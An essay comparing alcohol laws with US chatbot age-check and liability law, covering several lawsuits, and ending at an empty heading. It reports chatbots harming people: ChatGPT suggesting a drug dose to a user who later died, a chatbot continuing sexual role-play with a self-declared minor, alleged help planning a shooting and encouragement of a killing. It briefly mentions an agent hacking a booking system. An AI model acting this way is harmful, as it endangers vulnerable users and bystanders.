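The usual reason for an age limit is that young people judge risk less well. The same amount of alcohol also puts them in more danger. *Preventing Impaired Driving* (Hingson, Heeren and Winter, 1999) explains that a given rise in blood alcohol increases the risk of a fatal crash more for drivers under 21 than for older ones. Age is a crude measure of judgement, since some 17-year-olds are more sensible than some 30-year-olds, but a bartender can check it in seconds.

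### Lowering and raising the drinking age

Most American states set the drinking age at 21 after Prohibition. Between 1970 and 1975, 29 of them lowered it to 18, 19 or 20, around the time the voting age came down. Researchers soon reported more crashes among teenagers, and 16 states raised the age again between 1976 and the start of 1983. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, and by 1988 every state had set it at 21.

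These reversals let researchers measure the effects of both lowering and raising the drinking age. Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar (1996), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, counted 29 studies of increases since the early 1980s. Twenty found significant falls in crashes among people under 21, three clearly found no change, and six were ambiguous. Many of the studies examined the same states in the same years, so the 20 findings of a fall are not all independent. *Environmental and Contextual Considerations* describes a larger review, which found that alcohol-related crashes rose by 10% when states lowered the age. When states raised it, such crashes fell by an average of 16% among people under 21.

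Teenagers also drank less. Hingson and colleagues report that 88% of high-school seniors in 1980 had drunk alcohol in the past year, compared with 75% in 1997. Alcohol-related road deaths fell by 59% among 15- to 20-year-olds between 1982 and 1997, and by 29% among everyone else. The drinking age can't account for all of this difference, because by 1998 every state had also banned people under 21 from driving after drinking any alcohol.

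In surveys, people who had grown up with a minimum drinking age of 21 also drank less in their early twenties than people who had grown up with a lower one. Some opponents of the higher age had expected young people to compensate by drinking more once they turned 21.

*Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, by Miron and Tetelbaum, is the main dissent. Using data from 1976 to 2005, they estimated that a limit of 21 cut road deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds by about 11%, or about 8% after they allowed for miles driven and stricter drink-driving limits. When they looked at states separately, they found that the benefit came from those that had raised the age before Congress pressured them, and even there it lasted little more than a year. Those states may have acted after unusually bad years, or their residents may already have been turning against teenage drinking.

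### What happens at 21

Comparing people just below and just above 21 gives an estimate of the drinking age's effect that does not depend on when each state changed its law. Carpenter and Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, found that people drank on 21% more days at age 21. Deaths rose by 9%, mainly because of car crashes, alcohol-related causes and suicide.

Carpenter and Dobkin's *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Crime* (2015) used records of nearly all arrests in California from 1979 to 2006. It found that people just over 21 were 5.9% more likely to be arrested than people just under 21, or about 90 extra arrests a year for every 10,000 people. Arrests for drink-driving rose by 26% and arrests for assault by 6–9%, but arrests for murder showed no clear change. Chalfin, Hansen and Ryley's *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Crime Victimization* found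 that people also become victims of crime more often at 21, with no such rise at other birthdays.

This is good evidence that legal access to alcohol harms some people who have just turned 21. It is weaker evidence about particular crimes, because Californians could also legally buy a handgun at that age, which might explain part of the rise in robbery and assault.

The jump also can't show that 21 is the right age. Miron and Tetelbaum point out that deaths might rise at whatever age people suddenly gained access to alcohol, in which case a higher limit would partly postpone the harm. A related worry is that people merely save their drinking for their 21st birthday. Carpenter and Dobkin reply that alcohol-related arrests should then rise sharply and quickly fall back, but the increase appears to last at least a year.

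*The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011) reports that more than 100 American college presidents and other officials have asked for the drinking age of 21 to be reconsidered, partly because they think it makes young people's drinking more dangerous. If secret drinking were the bigger danger, though, deaths should fall at 21, when people no longer need to hide their drinking.

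Raising the drinking age probably saved lives, although the number is less certain than official estimates suggest.

### Checking the shops

The drinking age seems to have worked with very little enforcement. Toomey and colleagues report that young-looking buyers without identification could buy alcohol at least half the time. Only about 5 in every 100,000 occasions of underage drinking led to a penalty for a bar or shop. The police concentrated on the drinkers. For every 1,000 minors arrested for possessing alcohol, officials acted against 130 sellers.

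The law may have worked anyway partly because many people obey laws out of a sense of duty. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking* suggests that the minimum age of 21 made teenage drinking seem less acceptable. The law may also have worked simply by making alcohol inconvenient to get.

Compliance checks can make sellers more careful. An official sends a young person to buy the product, then warns or punishes any shop that sells it. In one American campaign, illegal alcohol sales fell from 59% of attempts to 26% a year later, after three rounds of checks. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* included a comparison group. The refusal rate rose from 70.4% to 95.8% in the checked group and from 80.0% to 85.2% in the comparison group. The checked group improved by about 20 percentage points more, though it started lower and had more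 room to improve.

Warning shops that they will be tested may have no effect on its own. In a 2022 test of Lithuanian shops, close to 45% of the young shoppers could have bought alcohol, and telling the chains about the test beforehand made no significant difference (*A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age*). Shop checks also miss the main source of alcohol for underage drinkers, most of whom get it from someone over 21.

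A regulator could test chatbots the way shops are tested for underage sales, by opening accounts as a 14-year-old. This would be cheaper than visiting shops, and the tester could also record how the chatbot behaved after being told the user's age. That record is important because a user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, told a chatbot that they were underage, and it continued a sexual role-play.

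### Who has to check a chatbot user's age

Companion chatbots maintain something like a relationship with a user over many conversations. In an American survey that Gioino (2026) cites in *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 and found that 79% had used an AI companion or assistant, but only 8% had used a companion (*Log 207 Document Set*, 2026). The two surveys may have used different definitions of "companion", a term that lawmakers also find hard to define.

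California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It gave minors extra protection only when the operator, which is usually the deployer, knew that a user was under 18. A deployer that never asked users their age could often avoid having to provide this protection.

Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, replaces those rules. Most of its duties start in July 2027. Deployers must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that, for apps, the phone's operating system collects the user's age when someone sets up an account. The app's maker must then request the user's age bracket, such as 13 to 15, which the operating system and the app store provide. If a child set up the phone with a false birth date, the app may receive a false age.

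A website may get no such signal, so its deployer has to reasonably determine whether the user is a minor. Draft state rules would accept an age estimate based on the user's face, a government identity document, or a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether the user is a minor, but they would not accept the user's own statement of their age.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051-B in late October. From January 2027, the law bars deployers from offering features it lists as "unsafe" to any user unless they have determined that the user is not a minor. Under the text of New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), a deployer can accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult.

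Most other states have kept something like California's earlier approach. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared 12 state laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, shortly before the new California and New York laws were signed.

| Law | Who establishes age | What happens if nobody knows the user's age |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Nobody has to | The extra protections for minors don't apply |
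| California, Adam's Law | Operating system and app store for apps; deployer for websites | The deployer must find out or protect everyone |
| New York, S9051-B | Deployer | The deployer must treat the user as a minor |
| Colorado | Deployer, by commercially reasonable methods | The deployer has to estimate it |
| Georgia | Deployer, where the risk of sexual content justifies it | Depends on that risk |
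| Most other states | Nobody has to | Protections apply only if the deployer has reason to know |

None of these laws requires a developer to check ages if it only supplies the model inside another firm's chatbot, which makes sense because that developer has no direct contact with users. But several features that New York restricts, such as flattery and claims to have feelings, may come from how the developer trained the model. A small deployer can add instructions and filters but may not be able to eliminate these behaviors.

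New York's list is long and will affect ordinary assistants as well as companions. It includes personal opinions and any use of health or personal information the user gave in an earlier session. A chatbot helping a 16-year-old train for a race could not consider a knee injury mentioned the day before. It also could not use an earlier mention of self-harm, even though that might help it recognise a crisis. Adam's Law also turns off long-term memory for children by default, but it exempts information needed for the child's safety. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

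### Giving everyone the child's version

A deployer can avoid most age checks by making its product suitable for children and offering it to everyone. A bar could do the same by selling only alcohol-free beer. It would not need to check identity cards, and no child would be served alcohol, but adults would object to losing it.

How much adults lose depends on the protection. A chatbot that refuses to encourage suicide is better for adults too, and California already requires deployers to have a suicide protocol for all users. But the children's defaults in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a copy of Adam's Law, also limit chatting to one hour at a time and two hours a day. A deployer that applies these defaults to everyone can lift them only for users it actually knows to be adults, so an adult who wanted a third hour would still have to prove their age. Applying the defaults to everyone may suit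 a small story-writing app, but probably not a general assistant that people use all day.

Deployers can also exclude children, which frees them from most of Adam's Law but not the age check. Character.AI had already ended open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that offering minors a separate version is better than shutting them out. It also criticises a federal bill that would bar minors from AI companions, because companies that kept children out could leave their products unchanged.

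### How well age checks work

Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) distinguishes between verifying age (for instance, from a document), estimating it, inferring it from other information, and relying on parents. Large chatbot companies increasingly infer users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would predict which accounts probably belong to minors and give those accounts extra safeguards. Adults wrongly classified as teenagers can verify their age, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this may require an official identity document or a video selfie.

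Even a fairly accurate system for detecting minors makes many mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and that its system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The system would move 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults to the teenage version and leave 10,000 minors in the adult one. If only 20,000 of the users were minors, nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be adults.

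Recent tests suggest that some models do much worse than this when they have only a person's words to judge from. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six models a text by a 17-year-old and asked them to match it to one of three people, the other two aged 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 was right in 33 of 36 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20 of 40, and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42, where random guessing would have got about 14. Several models apparently took formal, careful phrasing as a sign of age. This was one text by one teenager, so it is weak evidence of average accuracy, but such a system might miss well-spoken teenagers in particular.

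Young children often talk to AI instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to three models. The models classed them as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. In one case, software between the recording and the model garbled the sound, and the model classed children aged 5 to 10 as being in their thirties and forties and gave made-up reasons. A developer testing its model alone would have missed this fault. Stewart and colleagues therefore recommend checking the complete product. In practice, much of that work falls to the deployer.

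*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), by researchers who build these systems, also warns against basing a serious automated decision only on a guess from conversation. It recommends human review and a way to appeal.

Australia bars children under 16 from holding social media accounts. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. One child can have several accounts, so these totals do not show how many children stopped using social media. Many children kept their accounts, opened new ones or passed the age checks, and some platforms let users retry the checks repeatedly.

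### Privacy, speech and other chatbots

A bartender looks at an identity card and hands it back, but an online age check can create a record linking a person's face or name to very private conversations. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* stopped using a service that asked for a face check because they feared being hacked or identified. New York tries to limit this risk by requiring deployers to delete age data immediately after the check, with narrow exceptions. Deployers must also offer at least one method that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to them. These rules are sensible, but users can't easily tell whether a company has followed them.

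In the United States, age checks also raise free speech questions. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counted 25 states with active age-verification laws in January, all aimed at sexual content, and the Supreme Court has allowed such laws. Public Knowledge argues that the Court's reasoning covers erotic chatbots but not chatbots in general, which minors also use to learn and express themselves. A broad age limit on chatbots is therefore easier to challenge in court than an age limit on beer, and a court could strike down part of a state's law before anyone has measured its effects.

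Blocked teenagers may also move to a less safe product. In March 2026 eSafety reported that two companion services, Nomi and Chub AI, had no dedicated safety staff or moderators. Anyone with a suitable computer can also run an open-weight model at home, with no deployer to ask their age. Before 1988, American teenagers could drive to a state with a lower drinking age, and research that Miron and Tetelbaum cite found that such differences increased road deaths near the border. It is uncertain how many chatbot users would do the same. A teenager who wants homework help has little reason to look for an obscure service, but one attached to a particular kind of companion may try hard to replace it.

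### Risks that don't depend on the user's age

Minimum ages don't prevent AI harms that are unrelated to the user's age. The agent that allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system would have been just as dangerous whether the customer was 15 or 50. A biased hiring tool harms applicants, who are not its users. Nobody can check a user's age when a model breaks out of a test or thieves copy it from its developer. Someone who wants help building a weapon may well be an adult who would pass an age check.

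Some risks vary with age but don't stop at 18. A 19-year-old may be just as lonely as a 17-year-old and just as easily misled by a chatbot that agrees with everything, but an age limit of 18 doesn't change the product the 19-year-old uses.

### Five questions about minimum ages

1. Does a customer's act trigger the harm? With alcohol it usually does, and keeping drink from young drivers prevents some crashes. With a companion chatbot, a young person starts the conversation, but the design may prolong it. An age limit can prevent that harm only by keeping the young person out or by giving them a safer version.

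2. Can the duty-holder see a warning sign? A bartender sees a face and a card. An app store has an age that somebody typed in, and a deployer has the conversations. A developer that sells access to its model through other firms may see some of the text, but usually can't tell who wrote it.

3. Can the duty-holder refuse the customer or change the product? A deployer can turn children away, shorten their sessions or switch off memory. If the model itself keeps flattering users or ignores a stated age, the developer is better placed to correct it.

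4. Is one failure survivable? A child's death is irreversible, but society can learn from these harms and change the rules, as it did with the drinking age. Differences between state laws will help researchers, and so might a firm cut-off at 18, although many people also leave school at about that age.

5. Can blocked users go elsewhere? Underage drinkers could ask an older friend, and most did, yet crashes still fell. A leaky limit can help when the harm depends on how much people use a product. It helps much less if the few who get round it are the ones in most danger.

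## Liability of sellers and servers for what customers do

A bar that checks every customer's age can still serve a 40-year-old who is too drunk to drive home. Most American states impose dram shop liability, which makes a bar or shop legally responsible for harm done by a customer who was drunk or under age when served. The bar can choose how to prevent the harm, for instance by counting drinks, training staff or calling taxis. Anyone hurt by a customer the bar should not have served can sue, and other bars may hear about the case and take more care.

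### What the injured person has to prove

Suppose a bartender pours a sixth whisky for a man who is already slurring his words, and the man drives off and hits a cyclist. To win money from the bar, the cyclist generally has to prove three things:

1. The sale was illegal, because the man was drunk or under age.
2. The bartender knew this, or should have known it. New Jersey's statute, for example, requires signs of drunkenness that other people could clearly perceive.
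3. The cyclist's injuries followed from the sale.

A bar is therefore not liable for a customer who hides his drunkenness well, or for one who walks home drunk and hurts nobody. If the man had drunk a bottle of wine at home and then ordered one beer while seeming sober, the cyclist would probably lose the case.

For a long time, judges held only the drinker liable, reasoning that selling a drink injures nobody and that a later crash resulted from the customer's own decision to drink. In the nineteenth century, temperance campaigners persuaded several states to pass laws that let families sue saloons. Courts later changed their position. In *Rappaport v. Nichols* (1959), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a claim against several taverns that had served a teenager who then killed another driver. The court reasoned that a tavern could easily foresee a crash because so many customers now arrived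 by car.

The brewer is normally not liable. It sold the beer legally to a licensed wholesaler, the beer wasn't defective, and the brewer never saw the customer. Even if a court made it pay, the brewer would have no practical way to stop the sixth drink.

Dram shop law mainly protects strangers such as the cyclist. Many states don't let an adult drinker sue the bar over the drinker's own injuries.

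### What happened to road deaths

The Community Guide published the main review of dram shop liability laws in 2011. *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*, by Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, found 11 studies. Six measured alcohol-related road deaths and linked dram shop liability to falls of 3.7% to 11.3%, with a median of 6.4%. In a state with 300 such deaths a year, a 6.4% fall would save about 19 lives.

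Two other studies counted all road deaths, with or without alcohol, and found a median fall of 4.8%. That is surprisingly large, because drinking played a part in only roughly half of all road deaths in the 1980s. At that share, alcohol-related deaths would have had to fall by nearly 10% to produce it. Some of the fall may therefore come from other differences between states with these laws and states without them.

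Two studies found that binge drinking itself fell by only 1.2% and 2.4%, both too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps bartenders stopped serving the few drunkest customers, or found them a taxi, without affecting how much most people drank. But people also misreport their drinking in surveys, so the studies could have missed a real fall.

Like the drinking-age studies, the 11 studies overlap, because all but one compared American states, often over the same years. Many states were also toughening their drink-driving laws at the time, and the researchers used different models to try to account for this.

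The remaining study looked at publicity about lawsuits. In 1983 and 1984, families of people killed by drunk drivers sued bars in Texas, and both newspapers and the alcohol trade press covered the cases. Researchers compared single-vehicle night-time crashes in Texas and the 47 other mainland states. Texas crashes fell by 6.6% after the first lawsuit and by a further 5.3% after the second. The margins of error are wide, ranging from almost no drop to more than 10% in each case, and other changes in Texas at the same times could have affected the figures. Still, the results suggest that bar owners respond when they read about another owner being sued.

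The review's search for studies ended in October 2007. The Community Preventive Services Task Force's official summary, *Alcohol Excessive Consumption*, warns that most of the evidence predates the late 1990s, when some states began to cap damages, shorten the time allowed for suing or require stronger proof. In 2015, Michael Scherer and colleagues published a study of fatal crashes that linked dram shop liability to a 2.4% fall in a measure of drink-driving by people under 21. This effect is smaller than most earlier estimates, although it concerns only young drivers.

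Bars commonly buy insurance against these lawsuits. Insurance could weaken the law's deterrent effect, since the insurer pays when a bartender is careless, but it could also strengthen that effect if insurers charge less to bars that train their staff. Rammohan and colleagues found no evidence on how insurance changes deterrence.

Dram shop liability probably prevents some deaths without limiting what sober adults can buy. The evidence is fairly consistent, but most of it comes from one country and predates many of the current limits on lawsuits.

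### Training servers and testing them

Police can also punish bars directly for serving drunk customers, though they rarely do. Rammohan and colleagues found only two studies of campaigns to enforce these laws more strictly. Both campaigns warned bars about undercover visits and offered to train their staff, and both studies used actors pretending to be drunk.

In Washtenaw County, Michigan, service to actors pretending to be drunk fell by 14.8% compared with bars elsewhere, and the share of arrested drink-drivers who said they had their last drink in a targeted bar fell by 36%. In Washington State, arrests linked to the targeted bars fell by 31%, but sales to the actors rose by 83% compared with other bars. It is hard to see how a campaign could make bartenders serve more people who seem drunk and also reduce drink-driving, so either the actors were a poor test or the arrests fell for some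 other reason. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

The results for training alone are also mixed. Oregon made training compulsory for servers in the late 1980s, and Harold Holder and Alexander Wagenaar estimated that single-vehicle night-time crashes had fallen by 23% three years later. Most training elsewhere has been voluntary, and a separate Community Guide review found too little evidence to judge it. A bartender who has learned to recognise a drunk customer may keep serving them if the manager cares only about sales. Rammohan and colleagues cite surveys in which bars that felt threatened by lawsuits served more responsibly, while police enforcement made little difference. Training may therefore work best where owners fear being sued.

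### What a pharmacist already knows

A pharmacist often has written records to consult, while a bartender has to judge a stranger by appearance. American courts traditionally held that a pharmacist's duty was to fill prescriptions correctly and that the doctor was responsible for warnings. Many courts still take roughly that view, but four cases show when a pharmacist has to do more.

In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (Pennsylvania, 1986), a patient had a prescription to use a headache medicine every four hours, with no stated maximum. She used dozens of doses and suffered toxic effects. The court held that the pharmacist should have contacted the doctor or made sure she understood the limits. The jury assigned 65% of the fault to the pharmacy.

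In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (Illinois, 2002), a pharmacy had a customer's allergy on file. Its computer raised an alert when she brought in a prescription for a painkiller that was dangerous for her, but the pharmacist overrode the alert, and she had an allergic reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court recognised a narrow duty to warn, partly because a telephone call would have been easy. The pharmacy had to act on the information it already had, but did not have to investigate customers' medical histories.

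In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (Indiana, 1994), the court held that a pharmacist should stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer keeps returning unreasonably early. Five early refills in two months are much harder to explain than one, which might only mean a lost bottle.

In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (Massachusetts, 2002), a pharmacy gave a customer a shortened list of a drug's side effects that left out a significant one. By choosing to provide the information, the pharmacy took on a duty to make it complete and accurate. The verdict was $357,000.

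These pharmacists owed their duties to the customer, whereas a bar's duty mainly protects other people. Both kinds of law are relevant to chatbots, because some of the lawsuits concern users who died and others concern people a user attacked.

### Visible signs in a chat log

Alcohol produces much the same signs in most people. New Mexico law also presumes that a bar served someone who was already drunk if the customer's blood alcohol is at least 0.14 grams per decilitre within 90 minutes of leaving the bar. No similar test exists for a conversation with an AI system, where a hunter, a crime novelist and a future murderer might ask the same question about guns in the same words.

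It is also unclear who has to notice a problem. A chatbot processes every message, but often no employee reads any of them. The company could then claim that it knew nothing, as could a bar owner who was at home when the bartender served the drink. That defense usually fails under dram shop law, because employers are responsible for what their staff notice at work. Courts will have to decide whether a company should have known what was in the messages its chatbot processed.

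#### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson was a 19-year-old university student in California who had used ChatGPT for about eighteen months. At first it refused to advise him on drugs, but over time it began to. One night in May 2025 he told it that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant-based drug, and asked whether a prescription sedative would ease his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous, then suggested a dose anyway and offered further help. He died hours later with both drugs and alcohol in his system. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026.

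All of the pharmacist cases except *Riff* closely resemble this one. As in *Happel*, the system didn't need to search for what Nelson had taken, because he had just typed it. His questions formed a pattern over many months, as in *Hooks*. As in *Cottam*, the company's product had given him dangerously incomplete information. A warning followed by a dose may have been worse than a plain refusal, because it made the risk look manageable.

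The conversation came about as close to visible intoxication as a chat log can. A safer reply would have included a refusal to suggest any dose, an explanation that nausea could itself be a sign of poisoning, and the number of a poison control centre. That reply would have been easy to write, and nobody at OpenAI would have had to read the conversation.

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Under dram shop law, his age alone would have made selling him alcohol illegal, but no statute at the time barred a company from offering a 14-year-old a companion chatbot. According to the complaint, he also told the chatbot that he was thinking about suicide, which anyone would recognize as a clear warning sign.

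Much of the complaint, however, was about the chatbot's design. For that, a bar owner who found a way to make every drink leave the customer thirstier is a closer comparison than one who failed to notice a drunk customer. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case and held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury never decided whether the design was defective.

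The problem of defendants who can't pay then arose with Character.AI. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney agreed to pay $20m to license the company's technology, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) adds that Disney is hiring much of the staff. So the technology may outlast the company that families would have to sue.

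#### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT gave the accused man, then a student there, advice that helped him plan the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, had sued OpenAI, which denies wrongdoing. A survivor filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

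The victims were strangers to OpenAI, as the cyclist was to the bar, so this is the case that most resembles a dram shop claim. It depends largely on what OpenAI should have known. The accused man exchanged about 13,000 messages with ChatGPT between March 2024 and the minutes before the shooting, according to News From The States. In her suit, Joshi cites his questions about politics, religion and school shootings. Her lawyers call his prompts deeply troubling, LegalReader reports, and argue that OpenAI should have recognised the danger. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

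Hindsight makes it easy to pick the worst lines out of 13,000 messages. Many people ask about politics, religion and past shootings, so those questions alone are weak evidence of danger, more like a customer's first drink than the sixth. Requests for help with the practical details of an attack would be a much stronger sign, particularly if they came together and close to the date. If the prosecutors are right about what ChatGPT told him, the weakest part of OpenAI's defence is that the system answered, because it could have refused without predicting what this man would do.

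A duty to warn others goes further than a duty to refuse. California's Supreme Court imposed a duty to warn on psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), but the patient in that case had made clear whom he meant to kill. Joshi's husband was a vendor who happened to be on campus, so OpenAI couldn't have warned him, though it might have been able to warn the police.

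Other suits fall between these examples. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes three that families and other plaintiffs filed against OpenAI in 2025. Two concern the suicides of users aged 16 and 23. The third concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly with encouragement from ChatGPT. In all three, the plaintiffs rely on messages in which the danger was apparently explicit.

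| Case | Possible warning sign | Who was hurt | What the system could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson | He stated what he had taken, after months of similar questions | The user | Refuse to suggest a dose and direct him to urgent help |
| Garcia | His age and, allegedly, talk of suicide | The user | Offer crisis help; the company could also have changed the design |
| Florida State | Alleged requests for help with an attack, among thousands of other messages | Strangers | Refuse to help; the company might also have alerted the police |

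Investigators who pose as children to test age checks could also pose as users in trouble. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews products for children, has done something similar. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October, partly because the chatbot didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. But scripted users may be easier to recognise than real ones, as the actors in Washington may also have been.

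### Which company is the server?

OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, like a brewer that runs its own bar, but many businesses deploy a model that another company developed. For example, a pharmacy chain could offer customers a health chatbot that uses a frontier developer's model, and the chatbot could suggest a dangerous dose.

The analogy with dram shop law suggests holding the pharmacy chain liable, since its role is closest to that of the business that served the last drink. The chain chose to offer health advice, wrote the chatbot's instructions and may hold the customer's prescription records. It can block questions about doses or pass them to a human pharmacist. The developer may see only text, without knowing who the customer is, and its contract may stop it from keeping that text.

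But the pharmacy chain didn't train the model that generated the reply. It is like a bar that hires a bartender from an agency and can give him house rules but can't retrain him. If he ignores a rule that any competent bartender would follow, the agency is probably at fault as well. Similarly, the developer can train its model to recognise when a customer describes an overdose. The chain should be responsible for problems that its own records or instructions would have revealed, such as an allergy on file. The developer is better placed to prevent failures that occur with any customer in any product.

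Lawmakers have not settled on how to divide liability among the companies behind an AI system. A New York bill would let people sue the "proprietor" of a chatbot that gives professional advice, meaning whoever owns, operates or deploys it. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes that the model provider, the firm that fine-tunes the model, the integrator and the deployer may all be different companies, and that several of them might qualify as proprietors. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would extend liability to deployers that substantially alter or misuse a system, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. That test may not cover a pharmacy chain that uses a model exactly as its developer supplied it but ignores an allergy in the chain's own records.

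### New Jersey's A5607

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would go much further than dram shop law. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill would treat chatbots as consumer products and give their providers a duty to ensure that using them doesn't injure the user. A provider could be strictly liable even if it hadn't supplied the chatbot to the user directly. The bill covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots, and violations of its specific requirements could cost $5,000 each.

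Members of the Assembly introduced the bill on 5 October 2026. Two weeks later its first committee approved it by five votes to one, with one abstention, and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, where it remained in mid-November. The full Assembly, the Senate and the governor would have to approve it for it to become law.

The wording comes from a model law that EPIC, an American privacy group, wrote with two other organisations. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) defines a provider as anyone who creates, distributes or otherwise makes available a chatbot. If New Jersey keeps that definition, the developer and the pharmacy chain would both be providers, and an injured customer could sue either without working out which one made the mistake. But the model law has no rule for dividing the cost between them, so a small business could have to pay for the developer's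 mistake unless its contract or the general law lets it recover the money.

Unlike dram shop law, the bill would not require a family to show that the provider had missed a warning sign. Nelson's parents would therefore have an easier case, although they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused his death. The bill's duty also protects only users, whereas a bar must usually compensate a stranger harmed by a drinker but often not the drinker. Joshi's husband was not using ChatGPT, so she would apparently gain nothing from this duty and would have to rely on ordinary law.

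Another New Jersey bill, A5090, is closer to how the law usually treats careless sellers. It would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain kinds of harmful conduct, but a company that had made reasonable efforts would have a defence.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require developers and deployers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, and to show that they have done so by testing their products and publishing the results. A company that relied on those results in court would at least have tested its products for such harm.

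### Is the harm really the chatbot's doing?

The old common-law argument for blaming only the drinker has returned in the chatbot cases. The argument is now that a person who commits murder or suicide acts deliberately, and that the same information may be available in a library. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, makes a version of this argument against Illinois's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, a bill with much the same liability wording as New Jersey's. NetChoice argues that engineers can predict and trace how a faulty brake pad fails, while identical words from a chatbot may help one person and harm another. It adds that AI systems keep changing after release and that nobody can predict all their failures.

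This objection has some force because Nelson had been drinking, and a court would have to ask whether he would have died without ChatGPT's advice. Under California's usual test, Ayanian explains, the defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. A bar can be liable for a crash even though the customer chose to drive, so a user's choice shouldn't automatically protect a chatbot company.

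The point about unpredictable users is a better argument against A5607 than against a dram shop rule. If an answer is harmless to most people, it seems unfair to make a company pay when it had no sign that this user was different, but fair when the user had just told it. NetChoice's point about change is weaker, because the company usually makes the changes and can use them to fix known faults.

Causation is hardest to prove when the chatbot gave no practical help. Joshi also alleges that the conversations supported the accused man's delusions and emboldened him, but no one can observe what he would have done that year without ChatGPT. Researchers could establish the effect of dram shop laws by comparing death rates across states, whereas a jury has to decide whether the chatbot affected what one person did.

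### Free speech

Unlike a drink, a chatbot's output consists of words, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that punish speech. Courts have generally refused to hold publishers liable when someone copies something dangerous from a book or film. If chatbot output had the same protection, much of the litigation over it would fail.

In *Garcia*, the judge said that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. This was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the case settled, so no appeal court will review it. The issue has come up again in Florida, where Joshi told the court in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

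Judge Conway's distinction between a product's design and the ideas it expresses is useful but hard to apply. A feature that keeps a teenager talking past midnight is clearly design. In Nelson's case the danger came from a sentence the product wrote, though the company's decision to let it recommend doses was arguably a design choice too. Courts hold pharmacists liable for dangerously incomplete advice, even though that advice also consists of words. A rule about personal advice to someone in evident danger would interfere much less with public debate than a rule about dangerous subjects in general.

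Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own system writes the replies.

### Watching the customers

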